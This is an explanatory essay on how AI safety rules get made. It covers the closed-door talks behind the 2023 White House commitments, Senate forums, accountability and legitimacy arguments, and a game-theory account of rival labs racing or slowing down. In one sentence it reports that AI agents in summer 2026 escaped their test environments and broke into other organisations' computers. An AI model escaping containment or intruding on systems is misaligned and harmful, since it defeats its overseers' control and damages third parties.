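# Closed-door negotiation and public deliberation in AI policy

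## What is the dispute about?

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven American companies had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No law required them to follow the practices they promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the first major commitments by top AI companies to governments.

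US officials negotiated the eight promises of 2023 with the companies in private, and that method has been in dispute ever since. Critics object that people who make rules this way are accountable to nobody outside the talks. Defenders reply that fierce competitors will agree quickly only if they can talk in private. The US government has since used private talks for other arrangements, including one in 2026 for examining new models before their release, so the dispute now covers much more than the 2023 promises.

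### From the May meeting to the July announcement

The contacts go back at least to April 2023, when Anne Neuberger, a White House adviser on cybersecurity, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and several other companies. According to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*, she urged them to consider watermarking, which marks AI-made images or sound so that people or software can recognise them. Watermarking was included in one of the eight commitments in July.

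A larger meeting followed on 4 May. The evening before, in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), a press officer told reporters that the meeting would be "closed press", with a summary to follow in the afternoon. One reporter asked whether the administration trusted the companies to check their own products, given the history of social media. A senior official answered that the companies had an important responsibility, and that the government wanted to discuss how they would fulfil their pledges.

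Vice President Kamala Harris led the meeting, and President Joe Biden dropped by. Four chief executives attended: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The White House summary (2023) lists ten officials alongside them, including the commerce secretary and the national security adviser. The group discussed how open the companies should be about their systems, how to check that the systems are safe and effective, and how to secure them against attack. Officials called on the chief executives to set an example of responsible conduct and to adopt safeguards in line with two existing government documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework. The chief executives agreed that more work was needed and promised to keep talking, but the summary gives only this joint reply, so readers cannot tell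 what any one company offered or resisted.

Seventy-eight days passed between that meeting and the announcement. At the companies' request, the White House hosted a further session on cybersecurity threats. Officials also met people from outside the industry. Biden met AI experts in San Francisco in June. Senior officials held a listening session with union leaders on 3 July, according to the White House (2023), and Harris met consumer protection, labor and civil rights leaders on 12 July. The White House also consulted twenty foreign governments.

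The White House consulted the foreign governments "on the voluntary commitments" but met the advocates to discuss the risks of AI, according to the official fact sheet, which survives in an archive copy as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). It is unclear whether any union or civil rights group saw a draft. The fact sheet also omits who wrote the text and what officials asked for but did not get.

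All seven companies sent a president or chief executive to the Roosevelt Room for the announcement. *Pool Reports of July 21, 2023*, one journalist's running notes for the rest of the press, records that Biden spoke for about five and a half minutes and left without taking questions, and that the executives followed him out (Smith, 2023).

### What the companies promised

The White House published the full text that day, in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. In short form, the companies undertook to:

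1. carry out "internal and external red-teaming", which means having staff and outsiders attack a model to find its dangers, including help with weapons or cyberattacks;
2. work toward sharing information about risks, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with one another and with governments;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, against hackers and disloyal insiders;
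4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognise AI-generated audio and images, through "robust provenance, watermarking, or both";
6. publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and proper uses of each significant new model;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

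The promises about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning models more capable than any available in July 2023. They therefore did not cover GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other leading models already in use. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

Much depends on how the commitments are worded, because a promise to "work toward" or "prioritize" something is hard to break. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden said that the companies had to test their systems and make the results public. Under the written commitments, however, companies would report their tests for dangerous capabilities only as far as they could responsibly disclose them. This limit may well be sensible, since a detailed account of how a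 model helps with a weapon is itself a hazard, but it lets each company decide what to disclose.

*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, found other gaps. The watermarking promise did not cover text. The companies had not agreed on when to release model weights for anyone to download, and Meta differed from most of the others on this question. They also did not specify how a bad test result would affect a launch, so the wording of the eight commitments allowed a company to find a serious danger, report it and release the model anyway.

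Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen. Wang and colleagues note that the White House changed the scope of the promises for the September group to models more powerful than the best each company had produced. Without that change, a company well behind the leaders could have signed promises about models it would never build.

### Two reactions

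Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, gave the objection its best-known wording on the day of the announcement. "A closed-door deliberation with corporate actors resulting in voluntary safeguards isn't enough," she told the Associated Press (O'Brien and Miller, 2023, *Biden announces AI safeguards after meeting with tech leaders*). She called for a much wider public deliberation, which she said would raise issues that companies would almost certainly not address voluntarily, because doing so might hurt their business models.

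In a fuller version of the statement on the AI Now Institute's site, Kak called the listed problems "comfortable to business as usual" and said competition and discriminatory effects had been left out. She said the companies had offered to research privacy and bias, but plenty of research on both already existed and people needed accountability. O'Brien and Miller made their own list of missing subjects, including jobs, copyright and the environmental resources that large models consume.

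Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Inflection and one of the seven executives at the White House, saw the same event differently. He said it was "a big deal to bring all the labs together", since such competitors would not otherwise meet. Suleyman had an obvious interest in praising an agreement that his company had just joined, but his observation does not depend on his motives. Frontier labs, the companies that develop frontier models, compete for customers, staff and investment, and a precaution that slows one of them can give the others an advantage.

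Kak was comparing the commitments with what a broader process might have produced, and Suleyman with no agreement at all, so their statements do not quite contradict each other. Someone could accept both and still not know whether the White House chose well, because that depends on whether a more open process would have brought the same companies to agree, how long it would have taken, and how much stronger the result would have been.

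The officials in charge did not present the commitments as sufficient either. Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, told Axios (2023) that legislation would have to give the government authority to hold companies accountable and to make their actions last. He also said the government had to "move fast", a lesson he drew from social media. The dispute was over how to make rules in the meantime and who would shape the agenda before a legislature took it up, since hardly anyone in July 2023 was defending voluntary promises as a permanent substitute for law.

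Events since then have strengthened Suleyman's point. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, and that no single lab felt able to slow down alone. A pacing agreement is an agreement among frontier labs to slow the development of more capable models until safety work catches up. It requires rivals to negotiate with one another, and it would affect many people who have no part in the negotiations.

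### Four things that "closed-door" can mean

Closed-door negotiation means talks, between officials and companies or among companies, that outsiders cannot join or observe. Public deliberation is informed discussion of a policy in which people outside government and industry take part and the public can see the reasoning. One form is the mini-public, a group chosen by lot to resemble the population, which studies an issue before giving its views. Much policymaking fits neither definition. In a listening session, for instance, outsiders speak and officials listen, but the outsiders may never learn what the officials thought of their comments.

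Kak makes several complaints in one sentence. "Corporate actors" is about who took part, "closed-door" is about whether anyone could watch, and "voluntary" is about whether the result was binding. She did not complain that the text was secret, and could not have, because the White House had published the list, which let her name what was missing.

Participation involves both who attends and what they may do there. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, wanted corporate leaders to be part of the conversation but not to lead it, according to Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023). Her demand concerns the balance of influence, so inviting a few more people would not meet it.

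Meetings can also be more or less open to observers. Reporters had no access to the chief executives' meeting on 4 May and relied on the summary. When Harris met the consumer and civil rights leaders on 12 July, her staff brought reporters in for opening remarks, as Gaynor (2023) recorded in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of July 12, 2023*. Full transcripts or a live broadcast would show the public more than either arrangement did.

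Officials can still publish the result after wholly private talks, as the White House did in 2023. In August 2026 the Trump administration announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for pre-release review, in which the government examines a model before the public can use it, but did not disclose its contents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reportedly seen a draft and sent in edits (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

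It is slightly too strong to call the 2023 commitments unenforceable, as people usually do. They carried no penalties, and Wang and colleagues, who later scored the companies' public record at 53% on average, point out that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor compliance. But the law firm Kelley Drye argued in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just “Voluntary”* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against a company that broke its commitments. The FTC can challenge statements that mislead consumers, and it had already brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary US–EU privacy scheme. With this power, it could hold a company to its public statements but could not add anything the company had declined to promise, and vague promises are difficult to prove false.

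The table compares the 2023 commitments with four other cases. In one, the Commerce Department used an export-control order in June 2026 to force Anthropic to take two models offline. Gioino reported that five senators later asked the administration to explain its standards and legal authority for such orders. Another case is an FTC draft policy from July 2026 on companies that steer their AI systems against consumers' reasonable expectations. Reed Smith summarised the draft in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*.

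| Case | Who took part? | Could outsiders watch? | Was the text public? | Could anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Officials and seven companies; foreign governments consulted | No | Yes, in full | No penalties; perhaps indirectly, through the FTC |
| Harris's meeting with advocates, July 2023 | Officials and consumer, labor and civil rights leaders | Reporters heard opening remarks | Summary only | Nothing to enforce |
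| Commerce Department order, June 2026 | Government; senators asked which agencies decide | No | Senators were still asking for the standards in August | Yes |
| FTC draft policy, July 2026 | Anyone may comment on the draft | Draft open to view before it is final | Yes | Yes, under existing consumer law |
| Pre-release review framework, August 2026 | Officials and AI companies | No | Not when the administration announced it | No |

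These features do not always occur together, though five cases are too few to show how often they do. The 2023 commitments and the 2026 review framework were both voluntary and both came out of private talks with companies, but people could read only the 2023 commitments. The Commerce Department's order had full legal force but very little openness. The FTC draft combined force with an invitation to comment.

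The dispute is therefore about degrees on each of the four, and the people in it care about different ones. Those who want accountability, a duty to explain one's conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences, have most to gain from a published text and a means of enforcing it. For those concerned with legitimacy, which gives people subject to a decision reason to accept it even when they disagree, it probably matters more who took part and whether the reasoning was visible. Those who worry about capture, in which rules are bent toward the interests of the firms they ought to restrain, look first at who takes part.

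This leaves more positions open than the two in the headlines. Someone can defend keeping talks private while rivals bargain and still want the result published, and even made binding, the next day. A live broadcast of talks among the same seven companies would do little to satisfy a critic who objects to who was invited.

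## What do critics say is missing when safeguards are negotiated in private?

Critics say that private talks leave nobody accountable. The Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information.

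With that definition, the critics' argument runs as follows:

1. People who set safeguards for frontier models, the most capable AI models so far available, make decisions that affect many people outside government and the industry.
2. Anyone who makes such decisions should have to explain them to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences.
3. When officials and companies negotiate voluntary commitments in private, no forum outside the talks can do all of this.
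4. Private negotiation of voluntary commitments therefore lets people make such decisions without the accountability they ought to have.

Few people on either side would dispute the first two premises. The third needs to be checked separately for the companies and the officials, because each group has something to explain.

The companies were answerable for keeping their promises, but they had no duty to account to a particular forum, and no forum had a right to question them. In 2023 they promised to publish reports on significant new models. Bovens does not count releasing information to the general public as giving an account, because a particular forum has to receive it and be able to respond. No public body had the job of questioning the companies about their reports. Anyone could still judge the companies by comparing their promises with what they did. The companies also faced possible,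 though weak, consequences. Bovens counts bad publicity as one, and the FTC might have pursued a company for misleading consumers.

Officials had to answer for the bargain itself. Congress can summon them, reporters can question them, and voters can replace the president, but all three had too little information. A member of Congress who wondered whether officials had pressed for a duty to halt dangerous launches had no document to start from. The third premise is therefore roughly right about the companies but too strong about the officials.

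Morar and Trivedi (2023), in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count*, called the companies' voluntary commitments "vague or incomplete when it comes to accountability, enforcement, and timelines". They proposed target dates, interim reports, independent audits and penalties that companies and civil society groups would define together. The companies could have agreed to all of these in the private meetings that produced the commitments.

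Inviting more people to the talks would not have improved accountability much. Bovens separates accountability, in which an actor answers for something it has done, from participation, in which people contribute before a decision. A union leader who sits in on a negotiation may influence the text, but gains no power to make anyone answer for it a year later.

### Legitimacy without participation

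Participation can still add to the legitimacy of a decision. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, where people may accept a decision because they or their representatives took part in it, from output legitimacy, where they may accept it because it deals well with their problems. Vivien Schmidt, a political scientist at Boston University, later added throughput legitimacy, which comes from the quality of the process in between, including its fairness and transparency.

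A private deal can do well when judged only by its output. Suppose the companies keep a promise to test whether new models could help someone make biological weapons, and one of them finds a danger and fixes it. People who never heard of the meeting are safer, which gives them a good reason to accept the deal even though they took no part in it and could not see how the parties reached it.

This defence requires evidence that the results are good, and under a voluntary deal most of that evidence comes from the companies. People also disagree about which results matter. Kak (2023) asked "safety for whom?" in *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, given at the AI Safety Summit, a British meeting of governments and AI companies. She recalled Harris's examples from the day before, of an elderly person who loses health coverage and of someone who goes to prison because of faulty facial recognition.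 A promise about weapons testing helps neither of them. Whether the results count as good therefore depends on which problems the negotiators chose to address.

### Missing subjects and missing people

If an important company will not discuss a subject, officials who want it to sign a voluntary deal have a reason to leave that subject out of the draft, and nobody has to veto it openly. This would explain the gaps that Kak saw in July 2023, when she said competition was missing from the list. Griffin (2023), a vice president at Mozilla, found another gap in *How to Avoid Repeating the Self-Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, complaining that the commitments concentrated on guarding proprietary information and did not explore open-source models.

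However, government officials also took part in the negotiations, and they can take up elsewhere what companies keep out of one negotiation. Kak herself pointed out at the British summit that Biden had asked the FTC, in his recent executive order on AI, to consider rules for fair competition. Competition was missing from the July commitments but had entered federal policy by the end of October. The objection is stronger when there is no other way to address an omitted subject, or when legislators later use the private list as their starting point.

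Critics also object that people whom AI affects have no voice in such talks. Griffin thought that large companies had monopolised the dialogue while academics and civil society groups were absent. Smaller firms also worry that their biggest rivals will help write rules that only big firms can afford to follow. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, raised a similar concern in September 2023 when she said that tech billionaires who wanted rules to "protect their near-monopolies" should lobby in public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023).

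Representation works properly only if voters can find out afterwards what their representatives did, and the White House did not disclose what its side did in the 2023 talks. Defenders of private talks can still reply that elected leaders speak for the people who are absent. Kak wanted those who represent public interests to drive the discussion, and elected officials would presumably qualify. The 2023 promises also bound only the companies that made them, so they placed no burden on small firms outside the talks.

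### Dependence on industry and pressure for law

Officials know less about frontier models than the companies that build them. An official who needs a company's help to understand or test a model has a reason not to offend the company, and may gradually adopt its view of the problem. This kind of capture can happen without bribery or bad faith. Officials still depend on companies' cooperation. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported in May 2026 that a federal testing centre had begun making voluntary agreements with developers so that it could evaluate models for national security risks.

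Officials would know even less if they kept companies at a distance, and private contact does not always soften a legislator. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told the Washington Examiner that he had met Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, shortly before Smith testified to his subcommittee. He said industry witnesses had helped inform a framework he had just written with the Republican senator Josh Hawley. The framework would have required AI developers to register with an independent oversight board and denied them the legal shield that protects websites from liability for users' posts. But Blumenthal had questioned Microsoft in a public hearing as well as in private.

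Nonnecke (2023), in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, expected the commitments to make officials less dependent on the companies. The promised reports would give the FTC evidence, and the promised access would let outside researchers look for flaws. Both benefits depend on the companies keeping their promises.

The fourth objection is that a deal that looks like action can make legislation seem less urgent. Companies that have signed one can also point to it when a legislator proposes something stricter. Gill (2023), in *Statement on Big Tech Companies’ Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards*, applauded the White House for the commitments but called them "no substitute" for legislation. Morar and Trivedi warned that the U.S. legislation meant to replace the commitments could take a long time to arrive.

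The White House had presented the commitments only as a stopgap, but Nonnecke doubted that legislation was a realistic alternative. Party politics often block AI bills in Congress, and companies can challenge mandatory rules in court. A court had already struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish data about political advertisements, ruling that it violated the platforms' freedom of speech. Voluntary disclosure does not raise this free-speech problem.

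A deal described as a stopgap can still delay something better. Whether a private process causes such a delay depends on what legislators do afterward, and the best-known American case is a series of meetings in the Senate.

### Senator Schumer's nine forums

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, announced a series of AI Insight Forums. He argued that committee hearings alone would not be enough, because AI was changing so quickly and Congress had so little experience of legislating on it. He wanted experts to talk to one another "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", as VentureBeat quoted him. Schumer, his fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young held nine sessions between 13 September and 6 December. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023’s most pleasant surprise*, put the number of guests at 165.

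The first session drew the most famous guests, including Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The participant list in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) also includes three union presidents, several civil rights leaders and a researcher from Berkeley, so Lazzaro was wrong to write that the session consisted only of powerful tech executives. Still, about 60% of the guests came from prominent tech companies, according to Miller's *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (2023), the fullest record of the series.

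Later sessions were more mixed. Of the 108 people who had attended by the end of the sixth, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. Unions sent five of the fifteen guests to the session on work. But the 21 guests at the session on national security included only two civil liberties groups and one union, and most of the others had ties to the tech or defence industries.

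Being invited did not guarantee much time to speak. Sixteen guests shared two hours at the session on high-impact uses of AI. Several attendees told Miller that the chief executive of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, took up a notable amount of the time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about discrimination by banks' algorithms but never got the chance.

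One exchange at the eighth session bears on the worry about dependence. Schumer asked each guest to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. If Russell was right, a senator who had asked only the industry would have gotten a badly slanted estimate, whereas the senators at the session heard the other estimates within minutes.

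The organisers of the closed-door forums kept out the press and the public, but they released the guests' names and many of their written statements, including those in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Sen. Chuck Schumer's office. The public learned about the discussion itself mostly from participants who chose to describe it.

More than 60 senators came to the first morning session, Axios (2023) reported, but they could only submit questions to the executives in writing, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*. "We have a forum for doing that. It's called a hearing," Warren told the Washington Examiner, adding that witnesses at hearings sometimes testify under oath and that senators can ask them tough questions. Her objection matches Bovens's point about questioning, and she was one of the people supposed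 to do it. Hawley stayed outside and told Communications Daily (2023) that tech moguls should not dictate legislation. John Thune, a member of the Republican leadership, found the format inefficient and hoped the Senate would return to its regular committee process.

The organisers defended the private format. Rounds told NBC News that it would prevent "grandstanding" and make senators comfortable asking about an unfamiliar subject. The second reason was odd, because senators could not ask questions aloud at the meeting. That rule seems to have loosened later, since Mike Capps, the head of an AI company, told Lazzaro that he was surprised by how strong the senators' questions were at the seventh session. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom met, and described the forums as an addition to committee hearings. Young challenged the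 critics to name experts missing from the guest list. Bernie Sanders, who attacks corporate power as often as Warren does, did not object to the format.

### The roadmap and the "stalling tactic"

The four senators in the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published their conclusions in a 31-page policy roadmap on 15 May 2024. Their most definite request was for at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence, a target they took from an earlier federal commission. They were much less definite about restraints. They supported a comprehensive data privacy law and encouraged committees to write legislation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. But they only asked committees to consider whether AI developers needed clearer rules on liability, and to work out when the government should require an evaluation before a model's release. MeriTalk noted that the roadmap endorsed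 none of the pending bills on AI in elections, although Schumer strongly supported three of them in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap*.

*US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) records that most civil society groups disliked the Senate roadmap. The law professor Spencer Overton found the word "bias" in it only three times, twice in the appendix. Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, complained that it never mentioned market concentration. Kak had found similar gaps in the White House commitments, but this time critics of the industry had taken part in the discussions. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who attended the second forum, said that participants had repeatedly asked for research on AI in its social setting, but that the senators had favoured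 narrow technical work. If so, inviting a wider range of people affected the discussions more than the roadmap.

Business groups were happier with the roadmap. Richards (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, found that many of its more than 80 recommendations matched positions the Chamber had long held. The overlap doesn't prove that business shaped the text. One shared recommendation was to fund a national computing resource for AI researchers, which universities would presumably welcome too.

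The AI Now Institute made the harshest charge. Its two directors, Kak and Myers West, said the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic", a careful wording that describes the forums' effect without claiming that anyone planned a delay. They argued that Congress already had ample evidence and plenty of ideas for regulation. In their view, the forums diverted the momentum into a private process that industry dominated, and ended with a list of proposals when little time remained to pass a law. It is fair to say that industry dominated the first session and the one on national security, but the claim is too strong for the series as a whole.

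The timetable partly supports the charge. In September 2023 Schumer promised legislation within months. In December Rounds spoke of "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Five months later the roadmap left the work to the committees, and Schumer now hoped for laws by the end of 2024. He defended this by saying that committees had always done the legislating, and that more than 70 senators had attended at least one forum and were starting to use what they had learned.

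### What Congress has passed since

Congress did not pass a general AI law in 2024 and still has not. Buchanan's *AI Legislative Status*, a law firm's summary from summer 2026, lists only one AI bill passed by the Congress elected in 2024. The bill made it a crime to share AI-generated deepfakes and "revenge porn", and the roadmap had recommended considering legislation on that problem. The list omits the defence act of December 2025, which included provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026).

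Eleven other AI bills cleared a House committee in July 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. A separate bill was still waiting for a hearing. It would require developers of frontier models to publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. The September 2026 accord between President Trump and the heads of the leading companies was also voluntary. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described advocates, experts and even industry leaders who were still urging Congress to intervene.

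The delay is clear, but the forums probably did not cause it. Committees kept working while the forums went on, and Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, told Axios that the first forum was speeding up her committee's work. Congress also did little better in 2025 and 2026, long after the forums had ended and with Republicans in control. Buchanan reported that the same committee postponed a package of AI bills in July 2026 because its members could not reach a bipartisan agreement. Still, the forums took up much of a year in which senators of both parties said they wanted to act, and at the end of it the committees still had most of the bills to write.

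Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and their senators re-elected Schumer as leader on 1 December. His opponent, Chris Van Hollen, had backed a joint congressional committee on AI. Schumer had not said whether he would support one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

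## Why might rival labs need to negotiate in private?

Defenders of closed-door negotiation have to show both that frontier labs can only slow down together and that the labs need privacy to arrange it. The case for the first claim is considerably stronger.

### Why neither lab slows down alone

Suppose two labs must each choose between racing ahead with a more capable model and slowing down until safety work catches up. If both slow down, each gets an illustrative payoff of 3, because the technology is safer and neither falls behind. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4, and the lab that slowed down gets 0 because it gave up customers and influence for no benefit.

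| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Suppose Labs A and B must each choose whether to race or slow down, without knowing what the other will do. If B slows down, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the name to the AI labs in July 2026.

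When Anthropic overhauled its safety policy and loosened the rules it had set for itself, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models while competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026).

Now suppose that a lab pays a penalty of 2 if it races while the other slows down. Its payoff falls from 4 to 2, less than the 3 it would get by slowing down too. Neither lab can gain by breaking a mutual slowdown, so the slowdown is stable. But a lab that slows down while its rival races still gets 0, when it could get 1 by racing too. A race between both labs is therefore also stable, and which outcome they reach depends on whether they trust each other.

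If A thinks that B will slow down with probability p, then slowing down is worth 3p to A on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing down is better when p is more than one half, so each lab has to think the other is more likely than not to comply. With a penalty of 4, any chance above one in four would be enough. With no penalty, a lab does better by racing even if it is certain that its rival will slow down.

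Legislators could impose the penalty by law, and customers or investors could impose one by leaving a lab that cheats. Rivals can also punish cheating by racing in later rounds. With the payoffs in the table, a lab gains 1 immediately by cheating but loses 2 in every later round, so it will keep the bargain if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. This threat weakens if AI begins to do most of the work of building its successors, because a lab that pulls ahead might never again have to compete with its rivals on equal terms.

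Penalties work only if someone can detect cheating. According to Geo News' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (2026), Anthropic compared detection to nuclear arms control but thought it harder because companies can hide model training more easily than states can hide missile silos.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued in September 2026 that labs already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). If he is right, a lone racer gets less than 3 even without an agreement, so the labs don't need one. But those incentives were evidently too weak to prevent the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped from their test environments and in some cases broke into other organisations' computers.

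### Which steps need a closed door?

If rival labs need privacy, they need it for what they must do to reach an agreement. The payoff table gives no reason to keep the agreement itself secret. A public promise may even carry a larger penalty than a private one, since more people will notice if a lab breaks it.

To set a common pace, rival labs need to know roughly how advanced each other's models are, including those not yet released. No company wants to publish that information. However, the labs can keep it confidential and still negotiate in public. An outside evaluator bound to secrecy could examine each lab's models and certify whether they had passed an agreed threshold. The public could then know the threshold and the result without knowing how the models work.

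A lab that admits to a safety failure gives its rivals a selling point and may give an attacker ideas, so it has good reason to withhold some technical details, but that does not justify hiding the failure itself. Independent researchers found more incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet, as WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported. Days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry should have "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents.

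American nuclear companies faced a similar problem in 1979, when a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island damaged the whole industry's reputation. Public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69% in 1977 to 46%, and that December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* recommends this arrangement to AI companies that do not trust one another. However, public regulators also oversaw the nuclear companies, and the article concedes that nuclear material is easier to count than algorithms.

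Rival labs may need privacy to make conditional offers. One lab might tell another, "We will delay our next model by three months if you do the same." If it says this in public and gets no answer, it has told investors and recruits that it is willing to fall behind, and it has shown its rivals how much it would concede. Keeping technical information confidential doesn't prevent this, because the lab needs to protect the offer itself. The offer needs to stay private only until the others accept or refuse, after which everyone could publish the terms.

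Bargaining in secret can also help negotiators save face. A chief executive who has told investors that the company will win the race may accept a limit more readily if outsiders can't see who gave way. This assumes that people are more flexible in private, which is a question for research on secrecy and candour. Secrecy also reduces accountability, as critics complain.

A neutral host can also help, because no company then has to be the first to ask for a meeting. King Charles III convened technology executives at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that several labs sent executives to Buckingham Palace on 4 December to launch a set of principles they had written. The principles are not designed to shape future regulation.

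Group size is a separate matter from secrecy, though people often mention them together. Three labs could keep everyone else out of the talks and still publish every draft. A small group does have an advantage if a single racer is enough to spoil the slowdown for everyone, and if each lab keeps its word with the same probability, independently of the others. With the penalty of 2, a lab needs that probability to be above 50% if it has one rival and above about 79% if it has three, because all three have to comply.

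Leaving out an unreliable lab does not solve this problem if the lab can still build a frontier model, because it has promised nothing and can race freely. The talks therefore have to include every lab that could undermine the agreement, even if its presence is inconvenient.

The real reasons to hide the bargaining itself, then, are that labs can make conditional offers and can concede points without losing face. In 2026 the labs bargained in private, but they also made several important moves in public.

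### The proposals of June and July

The Online Citizen's *Anthropic urges global AI pause as self-improving systems edge closer* (2026) reported that the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, published *When AI Builds Itself* on 4 June. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development if AI systems began to improve themselves faster than society could manage the risks, but it did not offer to stop. It said a meaningful pause would need agreement among several well-resourced labs, rules for starting and ending it, and somebody to oversee it. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026), Anthropic thought a pause by one company would be easier to carry out but would mostly change who was in the lead.

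This was close to a public conditional offer, but it was very loose and included no dates or thresholds for a rival to accept. Anthropic also planned to discuss the idea with policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies, a much wider group than the three labs that later held talks.

OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, so it was not strictly replying to Anthropic. It wrote in a report that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately set the rules, according to Chan and O’Brien (2026), in *Anthropic Urges Industry Coordination to Allow for a ‘Pause’ in AI Development*. The two positions are compatible, because a government can penalize a company that races, and the companies can help to work out what counts as racing and how an inspector would detect it.

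In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a combination of the two. He wanted a US-led body that would test frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American securities industry regulates its own brokers. The government would oversee the AI body, the industry would provide most of the money, and the staff would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

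Two weeks later, on 28 July, employees of the labs published their petition to Washington as an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted help building tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

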